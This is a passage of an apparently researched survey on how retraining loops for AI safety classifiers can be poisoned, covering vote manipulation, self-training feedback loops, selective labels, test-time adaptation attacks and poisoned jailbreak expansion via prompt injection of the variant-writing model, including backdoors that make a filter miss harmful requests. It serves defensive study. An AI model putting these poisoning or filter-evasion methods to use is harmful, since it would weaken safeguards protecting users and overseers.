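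Older detectors relied on different signs of coordination. *BotGraph* linked accounts that shared network addresses when they logged in and sent mail. It found more than 26 million bot accounts in two months of Hotmail logs. An account used only for voting sends no mail, and a hijacked account may connect from an ordinary home computer, so a detector like this could easily miss both. Ramachandran and colleagues found their method nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods for catching accounts that send spam.

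Their false positive rate was 0.17%. At a provider with 100 million honest accounts, that rate would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. The owners might never notice if the provider only ignored their votes, but they would lose access to their email if it suspended their accounts.

Gmail later faced similar attacks. Bursztein reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as legitimate, and that Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He gives no measure of how much any of them changed the filter. He advises operators not to give too much weight to errors that users report, and to run each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed.

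### False reports against legitimate content

Attackers can also use feedback to get legitimate content blocked. Bursztein calls this "feedback weaponization" and lists competition, revenge and covering one's tracks as motives. In 2017, for example, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. They targeted a ranking rather than a filter, but a classifier retrained on unverified complaints would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

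Zheleva and colleagues considered mailing lists and other bulk mail most at risk. An attacker could get a personal email blocked only by first reporting a nearly identical message, which is unlikely. A newsletter reaches many people in the same form, and some honest recipients already consider it spam. For a safety classifier, the closest equivalent may be a harmless request that many people make in similar words and that is already near the decision boundary, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine.

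False reports could also damage the standing of honest users. In Zheleva and colleagues' system, reports from trusted users decide whether a message is spam. If attackers gained enough trust to get a newsletter blocked, the system would penalise honest readers for reporting it as legitimate.

Attackers don't always have to file false reports. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz trained a spam filter in the laboratory to suppress genuine emails from an online voting system. They used spam containing words from those emails, so the label "spam" was correct for every planted message.

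In 2016, 4chan users tried something similar against Conversation AI, a set of tools that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw was developing to detect abuse in online comments. In a campaign called "Operation Google", they replaced slurs with the names of Google and other technology companies to make Google's system treat the company's own name as abusive and censor it. Andrew Couts reported in the Daily Dot that, at least at first, they wanted everyone to understand the code. The New Statesman described hundreds of such messages on 4chan, and BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* reported that the code had spread to Twitter.

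None of this coverage shows that the campaign changed a model. The Forward's *Online racists come up with new offensive codewords* described it as unclear whether the participants could fool Jigsaw's system. They could have poisoned it only if their posts entered its training data, and posts on 4chan or Twitter might never have been included.

Conversation AI could misclassify comments by missing the context of their words, even when no one was attacking it. MIT Technology Review's *If only AI could save us from ourselves* reports that the system often flagged readers' comments on New York Times articles about Donald Trump because they quoted him. The newspaper turned off automatic moderation for such articles.

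### Weighting reporters by their record

Zheleva and colleagues' system counts a report only if the user has a good record. Each user has a trust score between 0 and 1, and new users start at 0. When the trusted group has identified a message as spam, the system rewards early reporters:

new trust = old trust + α(1 − old trust)

If a user reports a message as legitimate after the group has identified it as spam, the system lowers that user's score:

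new trust = old trust − β × old trust

The system adds up the scores of the trusted users who reported a message as spam and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Users gain trust slowly when α is low and lose it quickly when β is high.

Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.9, and a user needs a score of 0.9 to join the trusted group. If the system rewards each user at most once a day, a new user needs at least 22 days to qualify. One disputed report then cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.09, and recovering takes another 21 days. Most honest users would wait much longer, because few people in the study reported spam every day and the version the researchers tested on real data rewarded only the first person to report each message.

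The researchers then simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious, and set the trust threshold at 0.9. Each cell below shows the share of the trusted group that was malicious, then the share of all honest users who belonged to the group.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 2% / 99% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 78% |
| α = 0.3 | 13% / 100% | 5% / 95% | 4% / 93% |
| α = 0.5 | 14% / 100% | 10% / 97% | 8% / 96% |

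The strictest setting kept out the malicious users but also excluded 22% of the honest ones. With α at 0.1, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.5 readmitted some honest users without letting in malicious ones, so the harshest penalty had no benefit in this simulation.

These results assume that malicious users mislabel content often enough to be detected. In the simulation, they were much more likely to vouch for spam than to report it correctly. When the researchers made malicious users more accurate, more of them entered the trusted group, even at the strictest setting. A patient spammer could report other people's spam correctly for weeks before vouching for their own.

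Trusting fewer people also leaves more spam unreported. In the tests on real data, 34,803 trusted users (less than 1% of the provider's accounts) reported 43.8% of the distinct spam messages that had got past the existing filter. That share assumes one trusted report is enough to identify a message as spam, and it dropped considerably when the system required more than one.

This method would be hard to use for a chatbot. An email provider can compare users' verdicts because many of them receive the same spam, but usually only one user sees a given chatbot conversation. The operator would have to check each user's feedback against labels from trained reviewers or another trusted source, and someone who gave feedback once or twice a year might never build up a track record.

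### Finding accounts that work together

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists signs of manipulated feedback, including unusual submission rates, a sudden change in the mix of ratings from one region or range of network addresses, and votes that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals. Honest users can produce some of these patterns too. If a new filter started refusing an ordinary request, thousands of people might complain on the same day, and a detector that discarded their votes would hide the mistake.

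Another approach is to count votes for more when they come from people who usually disagree. X uses it in Community Notes, where users propose and rate short corrections to misleading posts. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, tested whether coordinated accounts could defeat the central calculation, which predicts each rating as

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generously user u rates, and iₙ is how helpful note n is across viewpoints. The terms fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. If only like-minded people praise a note, their shared viewpoint explains the ratings and iₙ stays low. X normally shows a note only if iₙ is above 0.40.

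The system is vulnerable because it infers users' viewpoints from their past ratings, which attackers can choose. In simulations on historical data, Selvam and colleagues created accounts that appeared to hold a wide range of views. Fewer than ten ratings per note from such accounts could push 7% of notes that scored below the median over the threshold, or 10.7% if the accounts could imitate the full range of real users. They estimated the cost at about $30.50 per note, nearly all of it for phone plans to verify the accounts. The simulations left out X's other safeguards, including its detection of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes.

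The researchers also noted that stricter identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive but exclude some legitimate users, and that a higher threshold would delay good notes. X instead began to calculate a second score from ratings it had requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the overall one, X withholds the note. Anyone can still rate any note, but if X asked a random 1% of users for ratings, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts to submit the same number of requested ratings.

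An operator could accept training labels only from users it has chosen at random to ask. Attackers could then no longer choose which of their conversations to vote on, although the operator would occasionally ask them about one they had planted. But the operator would lose most unprompted complaints, including early reports of a new attack.

### Separating reports from penalties

Bursztein recommends that reports never lead directly to a penalty, and that the operator first assess whether they are authentic and combine them with other evidence. In a retraining loop, a report could send a conversation to a reviewer or another model to decide its label. A false appeal would then waste some of the reviewer's time, but it could not by itself train the filter to allow an attack.

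Under this approach, honest users whom the filter wrongly blocked would stay blocked until a reviewer examined their appeals. New users would at least have the same chance of a correct decision as established ones, because the label would not depend on a user's record.

Simply requiring more reports is less effective. In a discussion among network operators, one participant suggested waiting for at least two complaints about a sender before treating its mail as spam. Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, replied that spammers would get around this by "horizontally scaling", or spreading their activity more widely, and that mistaken reports shouldn't trigger blocks anyway.

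Operators also need to be careful about whom they punish for fake votes. Bursztein had seen many attackers boost innocent people's content, either to disguise their own activity or to get those people penalised. An AI company that automatically suspended anyone whose conversations attracted suspicious approval could end up suspending innocent users for the same reasons, at least where users can share conversations and others can vote on them.

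### Experiments on chat models

Some developers also use votes to train chat models, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that attackers might exploit those votes. These experiments don't measure how the same votes would affect a filter, because a chat model generates text while a filter assigns labels.

In the most direct test, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who could write prompts and vote on answers but could not edit the answers or the training data. The user prompted the model to produce a false claim and then voted for it. The researchers trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. Before training, the model chose false claims about invented animals in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51% or 65%, depending on how the researchers had written the poisoned prompts.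 Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the same 200 poisoned examples, the model did not repeat the false claims about animals or financial news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, the attack affected only 16% of its answers. In 60% of open-ended coding tasks, however, the model wrote the insecure pattern that the attacker had promoted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. The attack was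 also weaker with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The reported effect was only 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended ones.

*DPOison-VL* (2026) studies an attacker who can insert specially prepared preference data into the training set of a model that handles images and text, which gives more control than only casting votes. With 8% of the data poisoned, the attack took effect by the second pass through the data on two of the three tasks, and training through the fifth pass did not weaken it. Accuracy on ordinary inputs remained high throughout.

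Researchers have begun to test defences for models that keep learning after release. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) uses a language model to judge which claims from a poisoned stream another model may learn. Most of its tests use an attacker with a fixed strategy, but in one the attacker screens false claims before submitting them. A judge of this kind would add its own errors to a safety classifier's labels.

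*AI Integrity* (2026) describes how attackers might draw biased answers out of a public chatbot and reward them with thumbs-up votes, but it gives no real case. Nobody seems to have tested this attack on safety classifiers, even in a laboratory. A filter's choice between "allowed" and "disallowed" is closer to a multiple-choice question than to open-ended writing, so votes might affect it strongly. A false vote could also damage a filter more directly, because a retraining loop that accepts votes unchecked would record it as the correct label.

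## Labels from the filter's own decisions

Most conversations receive no vote, report or appeal, so a retraining loop needs another source of labels for them. The easiest source is the filter's own decisions. The loop labels whatever the filter let through as allowed and whatever it blocked as disallowed. The filter's mistakes then enter the training data as correct answers, and the next version may repeat them with more confidence. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also exploit it.

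### Missed attacks that count as harmless

*The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes this problem at Gmail. Users reported the filter's errors but rarely confirmed its correct decisions, so Google had to take its examples of correctly handled mail from unlabelled messages. If fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it can enter training as legitimate mail.

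Suppose 10,000 people receive the same new spam message and 20% of them report it. The training data then contains 2,000 copies labelled as spam and 8,000 labelled as legitimate. The score that minimizes the usual training penalty is the share of copies labelled as spam, which here is 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the new version would let the message through. More traffic with the same reporting rate would give the same score.

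Better sampling can correct this. If the loop groups near-identical messages and discards the unreported copies of anything that many people reported, the 8,000 wrong labels disappear and the 2,000 correct ones remain. Google used several rules of thumb for this purpose, but Taylor and colleagues don't list them. A grouping rule would also make deliberate false reports more powerful, because a modest number of them could remove every correctly labelled copy of a newsletter.

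The problem is harder for chatbots. Usually the only person who sees a jailbroken answer is the one who asked for it, so successful jailbreaks might almost never be reported. The retraining loop would then have no reported copies to match against the unreported ones.

### Blocked messages and selective labels

Taylor and colleagues considered the problem worse for mail that Gmail had blocked, because many users rarely looked in their spam folder. Gmail also kept a reputation score for each sender, based partly on its own automatic verdicts, and immediately labelled mail from senders with very low scores as spam. A few wrong verdicts could therefore lower an honest sender's score and lead to more wrong verdicts, which users only occasionally corrected by clicking "Not Spam".

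Statisticians call this gap the selective-labels problem. It arises when a decision determines whether anyone learns the correct answer. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with the same problem.

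Reweighting can correct for uneven sampling, but it fails when some kinds of items never receive a label. If a filter blocks every message of a certain kind and none of them are ever checked, there are no labelled examples of that kind to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard methods often cannot correct for selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming, among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled.

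A bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, but an AI company can have a reviewer read a blocked message later without releasing it. Blocked messages lack labels because nobody has paid for that review.

### Self-training

In self-training, a model labels new data and then trains on those labels, called pseudo-labels. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes the usual rule for malware detectors. The system treats the model's most probable label as correct if its probability is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise leaves the item unlabelled.

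The rule depends on confident predictions usually being right. Suppose a filter with τ = 0.95 gives a new jailbreak a 3% probability of being disallowed. The filter is then 97% confident in the wrong label, so the jailbreak enters the training data labeled as allowed, and the next version may be even more confident in that label. Malware researchers call this self-poisoning.

Performance has deteriorated in detectors designed to learn from their own labels. *DroidEvolver* (2019) describes an Android malware detector that updates itself without correct labels or human involvement. Alam and colleagues report that its performance suddenly collapsed when later researchers tested it with a more realistic mix of harmless and malicious apps. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it relied only on pseudo-labels, which are labels taken from its own predictions. In another comparison,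 *MORPH* (2024) found that the improved version's models were already performing poorly as malware changed, and that updating them on their own labels lowered their F1 score by a further 2.65%.

Alam and colleagues also found that malware changed more than harmless software, which made their models less confident about malware. They therefore set a separate, adjustable threshold for each class. Safety classifiers may face a similar imbalance, since jailbreakers have a reason to change their messages and most other users don't.

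More training in each round can also make the labels worse. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) repeatedly trained a speech model on its own labels, starting with correct labels for 1% of the data. When each round made 50 passes through the data, the F1 score of the labels for stressed words fell from about 0.45 to about 0.24. Ten passes per round gave much more stable results, presumably because the model fit its own errors less.

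Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far such errors can grow. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k with the current model's labels. Suppose that a newly trained model exaggerates any bias in its training data by at most δ. Let a be the bias that has built up in the data after many rounds, and p = k/(m + k) the share of new examples that the model labels. The model's labels are then off by up to a + δ, and the human labels are correct, so the bias settles where

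a = p(a + δ)

Solving for a and adding δ gives the largest bias that the model itself can reach:

a + δ = δ/(1 − p) = δ(m + k)/m

If the model labels half the new data, its bias can at most double. At 80% it can grow up to fivefold, and at 99% up to a hundredfold. With no human labels, the formula gives no limit.

The researchers tested this on imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things. In the activities they examined, 70% of the people in the dataset were labelled as women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. This rose to 97% after 16 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new photographs. When humans labelled half of the new photographs, it was still 95%. In activities where men were the majority, the model's predictions shifted towards men.

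Self-training did much less harm in a simpler test with small pictures, half of them dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the labels, the share of pictures it called dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points. The first model had little bias to amplify. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6% during those rounds because the dataset was growing, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

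Taori and Hashimoto trace part of the problem to models that always choose the most likely label. Suppose two-thirds of a group of ambiguous messages are harmless, but the filter cannot tell which ones. If it always picks the more likely label, it will label them all harmless, and the next training set will contain no disallowed examples from that group. If the loop instead drew each label at random according to the filter's probabilities, about a third would be labeled disallowed. Many individual labels would be wrong, but the proportion of disallowed examples would stay about the same.

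The formula assumes the mix of incoming data stays the same and only the labels contain errors. An attacker who sends messages chosen for their effect on training breaks that assumption.

### Poisoning without choosing a label

Carlini's 2021 attack on unlabelled data directly exploited self-training to make a model give one target image a particular wrong label. The attacker planted images that formed a gradual series from a correctly labelled image to the target. As training went on, the model gave the first images in the series the correct label, extended that label to neighbouring images and eventually applied it to the target.

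Carlini tested the attack on three image datasets with three modern methods of semi-supervised learning, which train on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The attack succeeded in 67% of attempts when 0.1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned, and in 91% at 0.5%. Carlini made only eight attempts for each combination of dataset, method and poisoning rate, so these averages are more reliable than the results for any single combination. The poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary images, so a general accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

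Those figures assume that the attacker knows at least one of the labelled training examples. Without that knowledge, about half of the attempts succeeded when 1% of the data was poisoned. Every attempt still made the model mislabel the target, though often not with the label the attacker wanted.

More accurate training methods were easier to poison, probably because they learned more from unlabelled data. Additional correct labels helped in some cases. With one method, raising the number of labelled images from 40 to 4,000 cut successful attacks from five in eight to one in eight, but with the most accurate method, seven in eight attacks succeeded at either number.

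Carlini also tested a defence that tracks how the model's predictions for each unlabelled image change during training. The planted images mostly influenced one another, whereas ordinary images were influenced by many others. The defence used this difference to separate the two groups perfectly in every task, but it required training the model twice, and Carlini expected future attacks to defeat it. The experiments used only images, which are easy to blend gradually. Text is harder to blend this way, so the attack's success rates may not apply to a filter that reads messages.

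### Models that adapt during use

Some models use test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model to each batch of unlabelled inputs while it handles requests, for example to cope with photographs taken in fog. An attacker targeting such a model doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled retraining.

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) placed 10 malicious images in batches of 200 distorted photographs. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to another user's image, which the attacker had not altered, in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. The attack worked mainly through batch normalisation, which rescales a model's internal values using averages over the whole batch, so one person's image can affect the result for another's. Language models generally normalise each input separately, which would protect most text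 filters from this effect.

The attacker in these experiments also knew the model's weights and could see the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues compare this to a malicious insider. Mixing the batch averages with averages saved from the original training roughly halved the attack's success rate against a standard model, but adding more malicious images could still defeat the defence. *MedBN* (2024) later found the defence to be of limited use.

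Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, gave the attacker less information. Their attacker knew the original model but could not see its current weights or anyone else's images. On the other hand, half of all the traffic was poisoned, far more than most attackers of a large public service could manage. The results, on small distorted photographs, varied greatly between methods:

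| Method | Error rate without an attack | Error rate under the strongest attack on simple self-training |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Simple self-training (TENT) | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| Self-training with safeguards (ROID) | 16.4% | 17.0% |

Simple self-training more than halved the error rate on traffic without attacks, but under attack it did much worse than leaving the model unchanged. ROID gives more weight to confident and varied predictions and keeps blending the updated model with the original. None of the seven attacks in this test raised ROID's error rate above 19.1%. Su and colleagues concluded that earlier research had overstated the danger.

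They also added safeguards to simple self-training one at a time. Ignoring images the model was uncertain about reduced the error rate from 73.9% to 35.9%. Also requiring the model to give consistent answers on altered copies of an image reduced it to 20.1%. Ignoring uncertain images helped much less against poison designed to make the model confidently wrong, reducing the error rate only from 54.1% to 46.2%. A filter that trains on all its confident decisions could have the same weakness.

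### Verdicts copied between antivirus companies

An operator can also take labels from somebody else's filter. Antivirus companies have done this for years, helped by VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many companies' scanners and displays the verdicts. If other companies copy one company's mistake, the error can look like a consensus.

A German computer magazine tested this, as the Kaspersky analyst Magnus Kalkuhl (2010) later described. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, to label it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners detected the file as malware. Kaspersky then ran its own test with 20 harmless files. According to Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors*, Kaspersky said the results for 14 other scanners showed that their makers had copied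 its findings without checking them.

Copying may not explain every match. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (WeLiveSecurity, 2010), published by Kaspersky's rival ESET, noted that scanners also use general rules, which can wrongly flag a harmless file without any copying. At least two products had flagged another trivial program made with the same compiler and settings. The article said Kaspersky's false verdicts might have led companies to adopt a rule against files of that type. If so, the bad labels had spread to a file that nobody had deliberately mislabelled, as could also happen with a trained classifier.

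Dr.Web, another Russian company, sent out two slightly modified but harmless files and, by its own account, clearly described them as clean. MalwareTips' *Antivirus Makers Are Really Just a Herd of Sheep, Dr.Web Experiment Shows* reports that almost half of the antivirus products then on the market flagged them within a week.

In August 2015 Reuters reported allegations by former Kaspersky employees that the company had used this weakness to sabotage rivals. The former employees said Kaspersky had added malicious-looking code to common programs and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals would then block the genuine versions. Kaspersky denied this and said it had been a victim of the same technique in November 2012, when an unknown party tricked it into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. Reuters noted that the damage was hard to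 assess, since antivirus products produce false alarms for many reasons.

For a safety classifier, the documented tests are reason enough to be careful about counting votes from other models. If twenty filters all learned from the same labels, their agreement provides little more evidence than the decision of one.

### Getting independent labels

The most direct remedy is to have people, or another trusted source, label a random sample of unreported traffic. Suppose the 8,000 unreported spam copies in the earlier example are among a million unreported messages. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about 40 of them, enough for reviewers to notice. But correcting only those 40 labels would raise the spam message's score from 0.2 to just 0.204. The loop also has to relabel or discard the other 7,960 copies, or train only on unreported messages that someone has reviewed.

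Even a few independent labels can help. *MORPH* found that correct labels for selected samples reduced the damage from self-poisoning. But independent labels take time to obtain, and Alam and colleagues note that delays in labelling malware leave users exposed to new threats. Random samples are also likely to miss a new jailbreak that only a few people use.

Reviewing a random sample of blocked messages offline fills the other gap. If a filter blocks 19,000 messages a day and reviewers check 1% of them, they read 190. If 100 of those are harmless, the operator can estimate that the filter wrongly blocked about 10,000 messages that day. The reviewed messages can enter training with their correct labels, each given a weight of 100 to represent the unreviewed ones. When an input filter blocked a message before the main model answered, some messages will be hard to judge because reviewers can't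 see what the answer would have been.

An operator might also compare the decisions of two filters with different rules. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies a similar setting, where chance largely determines who decides each case, so one decision-maker may accept a case that another would have rejected. Letting the more permissive filter control live traffic would expose users to some attacks that the stricter one blocks, but the operator could avoid this by running the permissive filter only on copies of messages.

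If a separate model supplies the labels, the classifier doesn't have to train on its own decisions. *LFreeDA* (2025) does this for Windows malware. Its labelling model learns from old labelled files and new unlabelled ones, then supplies labels for the final detector, without repeated rounds of self-training. An attacker might still have supplied some of the new files, so this method doesn't rule out poisoning of the kind Carlini studied.

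The benefit also depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Suppose the classifier and the labelling model each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks will get past both, and the labelling model can correct most of the classifier's errors. If they miss the same attacks, the labelling model will correct none of those errors. Two models trained on the same data, or on each other's verdicts, are likely to be closer to the second case.

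## Synthetic training examples made from captured attacks

When a new jailbreak appears, the operator may have only one or two examples of it, too few to train a filter well. Synthetic expansion adds machine-written variants of the captured attack, all labelled "disallowed". Filters learn new attacks much faster this way, but expansion also multiplies the influence of whoever wrote the captured attack.

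### How Rapid Response works

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method because attackers kept breaking supposedly robust defences, sometimes within hours of release. It suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind, instead of trying to build a filter that nobody can get past.

The loop begins after a jailbreak succeeds, when a check that is too slow or expensive to run during a conversation finds the harmful answer. A second language model receives the prompt that produced the answer, as a reference example, along with a different harmful request. It summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to the new request. It repeats this for many requests so that the filter learns to recognise the strategy and not just one topic. The operator fine-tunes the filter on these prompts and a similar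 number of harmless conversations, then resets the threshold so that the filter refuses about as many requests as before.

Peng and colleagues tried this on six jailbreak strategies and three chat models, each behind Llama Guard 2, an open filter from Meta. The variant-writing model made 1,000 attempts per strategy. After the loop received one example of each strategy, new attacks using those strategies succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and attacks using altered versions absent from the examples succeeded 93.6% less often. For example, one strategy hides a request in a simple cipher, and its altered version used Morse code.

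Most of this improvement came from the variety of the examples. When the researchers filled the training set with copies of the captured jailbreaks, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered versions. With 1,000 variants per strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest cut attack success by about 40%, but results did not improve steadily across the models in between.

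The researchers also tested four methods that leave the filter's weights unchanged. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules from the same examples. With only one example per strategy, these rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they were much less effective against altered versions. An operator who chose rules over retraining would lose some protection but could make repairs more easily.

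### The cost in wrongful refusals

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and fine-tuning added the fewest refusals. It probably helped that the researchers had reset the threshold to hold refusals steady and that the harmless training examples also came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have partly fitted the filter to WildChat. People who use a chatbot for less common purposes could see a larger increase in refusals.

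Anthropic found such an increase when it tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack its filters. It split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the new classifier was blocking more general biology, and that training on extra harmless examples from advanced biology could probably correct this. False positives were still a concern in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that users might see more of them while the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

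Some of the harm may come from faulty variants. Peng and colleagues found many that did not follow the instructions given to the variant-writing model. In one case, the model was told to write a jailbreak asking for a bomb but wrote a request for a device that could warn a community of an emergency. A loop that labels every variant "disallowed" would mislabel this harmless request and train the filter to block it, even with no attacker involved.

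Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew how a rapid response system worked might design attacks around it, and called for more research on this.

### How much one submission can count

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, carried out such an attack on a copy of the system. They built the copy around Llama Guard 4, a newer Meta filter with 12 billion parameters, and used Google's Gemini models to write the variants. The loop started with 900 captured jailbreaks, 300 from each of three methods. Gemini turned these into 3,000 variants, and adding 3,000 harmless WildChat conversations brought the training set to 6,000 examples.

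The attacker in this experiment could submit jailbreaks made with one of the three methods, and nothing more. The labels, the harmless conversations and everyone else's jailbreaks were out of reach. Huang and colleagues calculate the expected number of poisoned training examples as

π × α × r

where r is the number of poisoned submissions, α is the average number of variants per submission, and π is the share of attempts in which a submission succeeds in misdirecting the variant-writing model. Here α was 1,000/300, or about 3.3, so 18 poisoned submissions could produce 60 poisoned examples, which is 1% of the training set. This is an upper limit, because π was below 1.

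The attacker's task was harder than a poisoning rate of 1% suggests, because the 18 submissions were 6% of the captured jailbreaks for that method and 2% of all 900. An attacker who sent them as ordinary traffic would also need the selection stage to choose them.

On the other hand, a loop with fewer captured attacks would give each one more influence. Suppose the loop still writes 1,000 variants per strategy and trains on 6,000 examples, and every attempt at misdirection works:

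| Captured examples of the strategy | Variants of each | Poisoned submissions needed to reach 1% | Share of the training set they would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 | 18 | 1% |
| 25 | 40 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues write that a single submission can expand into hundreds of poisoned examples, but in their own experiment it became three or four. Their statement fits the bottom two rows, which are closer to the situation rapid response is meant for, when a strategy is new and the operator has hardly seen it. An attacker who invented a strategy and used it first could, for a while, write every reference example.

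### Harmless requests that the filter learned to block

Each poisoned submission was a jailbreak that also misdirected the variant-writing model, an attack known as prompt injection. In these tests, the model wrote harmless text of a kind the attacker had chosen. The loop labelled all variants "disallowed", including this text, so the filter learned to block similar requests.

Confirming that each submission is a real attack may not keep poison out, because poisoned submissions can also contain harmful requests. Huang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each submission was harmful and whether it pursued the same goal as the original request. The model judged 97% of the poisoned submissions harmful, compared with 90% of the clean ones. It found that about 88% of the poisoned submissions and 89% of the clean ones kept the original goal.

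The first tests targeted the format of a request. The researchers presented questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, in five formats. They then repeated the test with GPQA, a harder set of science questions that the attacker had not used. Each row below shows a separate filter, trained with 1% poison aimed at one format.

| Targeted format | False positive rate, MMLU | False positive rate, GPQA | Highest rate on any other format, MMLU |
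|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 85.3% | 2.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 23.2% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.2% | 7.7% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

JSON, HTML and YAML are standard text formats for data or web pages. A filter trained without poison blocked almost none of these questions. The results on GPQA suggest that the filter had learned to react to the format rather than to particular questions. Such an update would amount to an outage for a business whose software sends every request in JSON, while people typing ordinary sentences would notice nothing.

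Poison aimed at a subject had less consistent effects. The false positive rate was 98% on professional law and 96% on econometrics, but 75% on international law, 73% on machine learning and 47% on high-school biology. Across these five tests, the rate on untargeted subjects averaged 4.7%. The econometrics attack affected untargeted subjects more than the others did, probably because econometrics questions resemble those in other quantitative subjects.

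The paper is less consistent about two other results. One attack targeted any question that mentioned ChatGPT. According to the main text, the filter blocked 98% of those questions and 19% of similar ones about Claude, but a figure caption gives 95% and below 12%. The two pairs may come from different training runs, since the appendix shows that changing the training settings could alter both numbers. Either way, the filter blocked nearly all questions about one company's product and a much smaller share of those about a competitor's.

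The discrepancy is larger for an attack on harmless requests in general. The false positive rate is up to 88% with 1% poison in the introduction, but 39% to 50% with 5% poison in a caption. More poison should not do less damage, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the attack. Both are far above the clean filter's rate of 0.8% to 3.2%, but neither is a reliable estimate of the damage from 1% poison.

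A broad attack like this would be hard to miss, but Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacker might want the operator to raise the threshold. Narrow attacks are harder to notice. When the researchers targeted programming tasks, the filter blocked all of them and none of the general WildChat requests.

These results depended on misdirecting the variant-writing model. When the researchers only added a product's name to otherwise normal jailbreaks, the filter blocked 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions about that product. Expansion evidently gives an attacker much less influence when the variant-writing model works as intended, because the variants it writes are then real jailbreaks and are correctly labeled.

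Huang and colleagues also report that poisoned submissions could plant a backdoor that made a filter miss up to 96% of harmful requests in one test.

### Two defences

The first defence was a screening model that checked each submission before expansion for attempts to misdirect the variant-writing model. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It missed more of the submissions aimed at programming tasks (24.1%) and multiple-choice questions (18.5%).

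The protection this offers depends on how many submissions the attacker needs to get through. If each had an independent 10.3% chance of passing the screening model, an attacker would have to send about 175 to get 18 through, but only about 10 to get one through. One is enough in the bottom two rows of the earlier table. Screening therefore works best against a strategy the operator has already seen many times, and worst against a new one.

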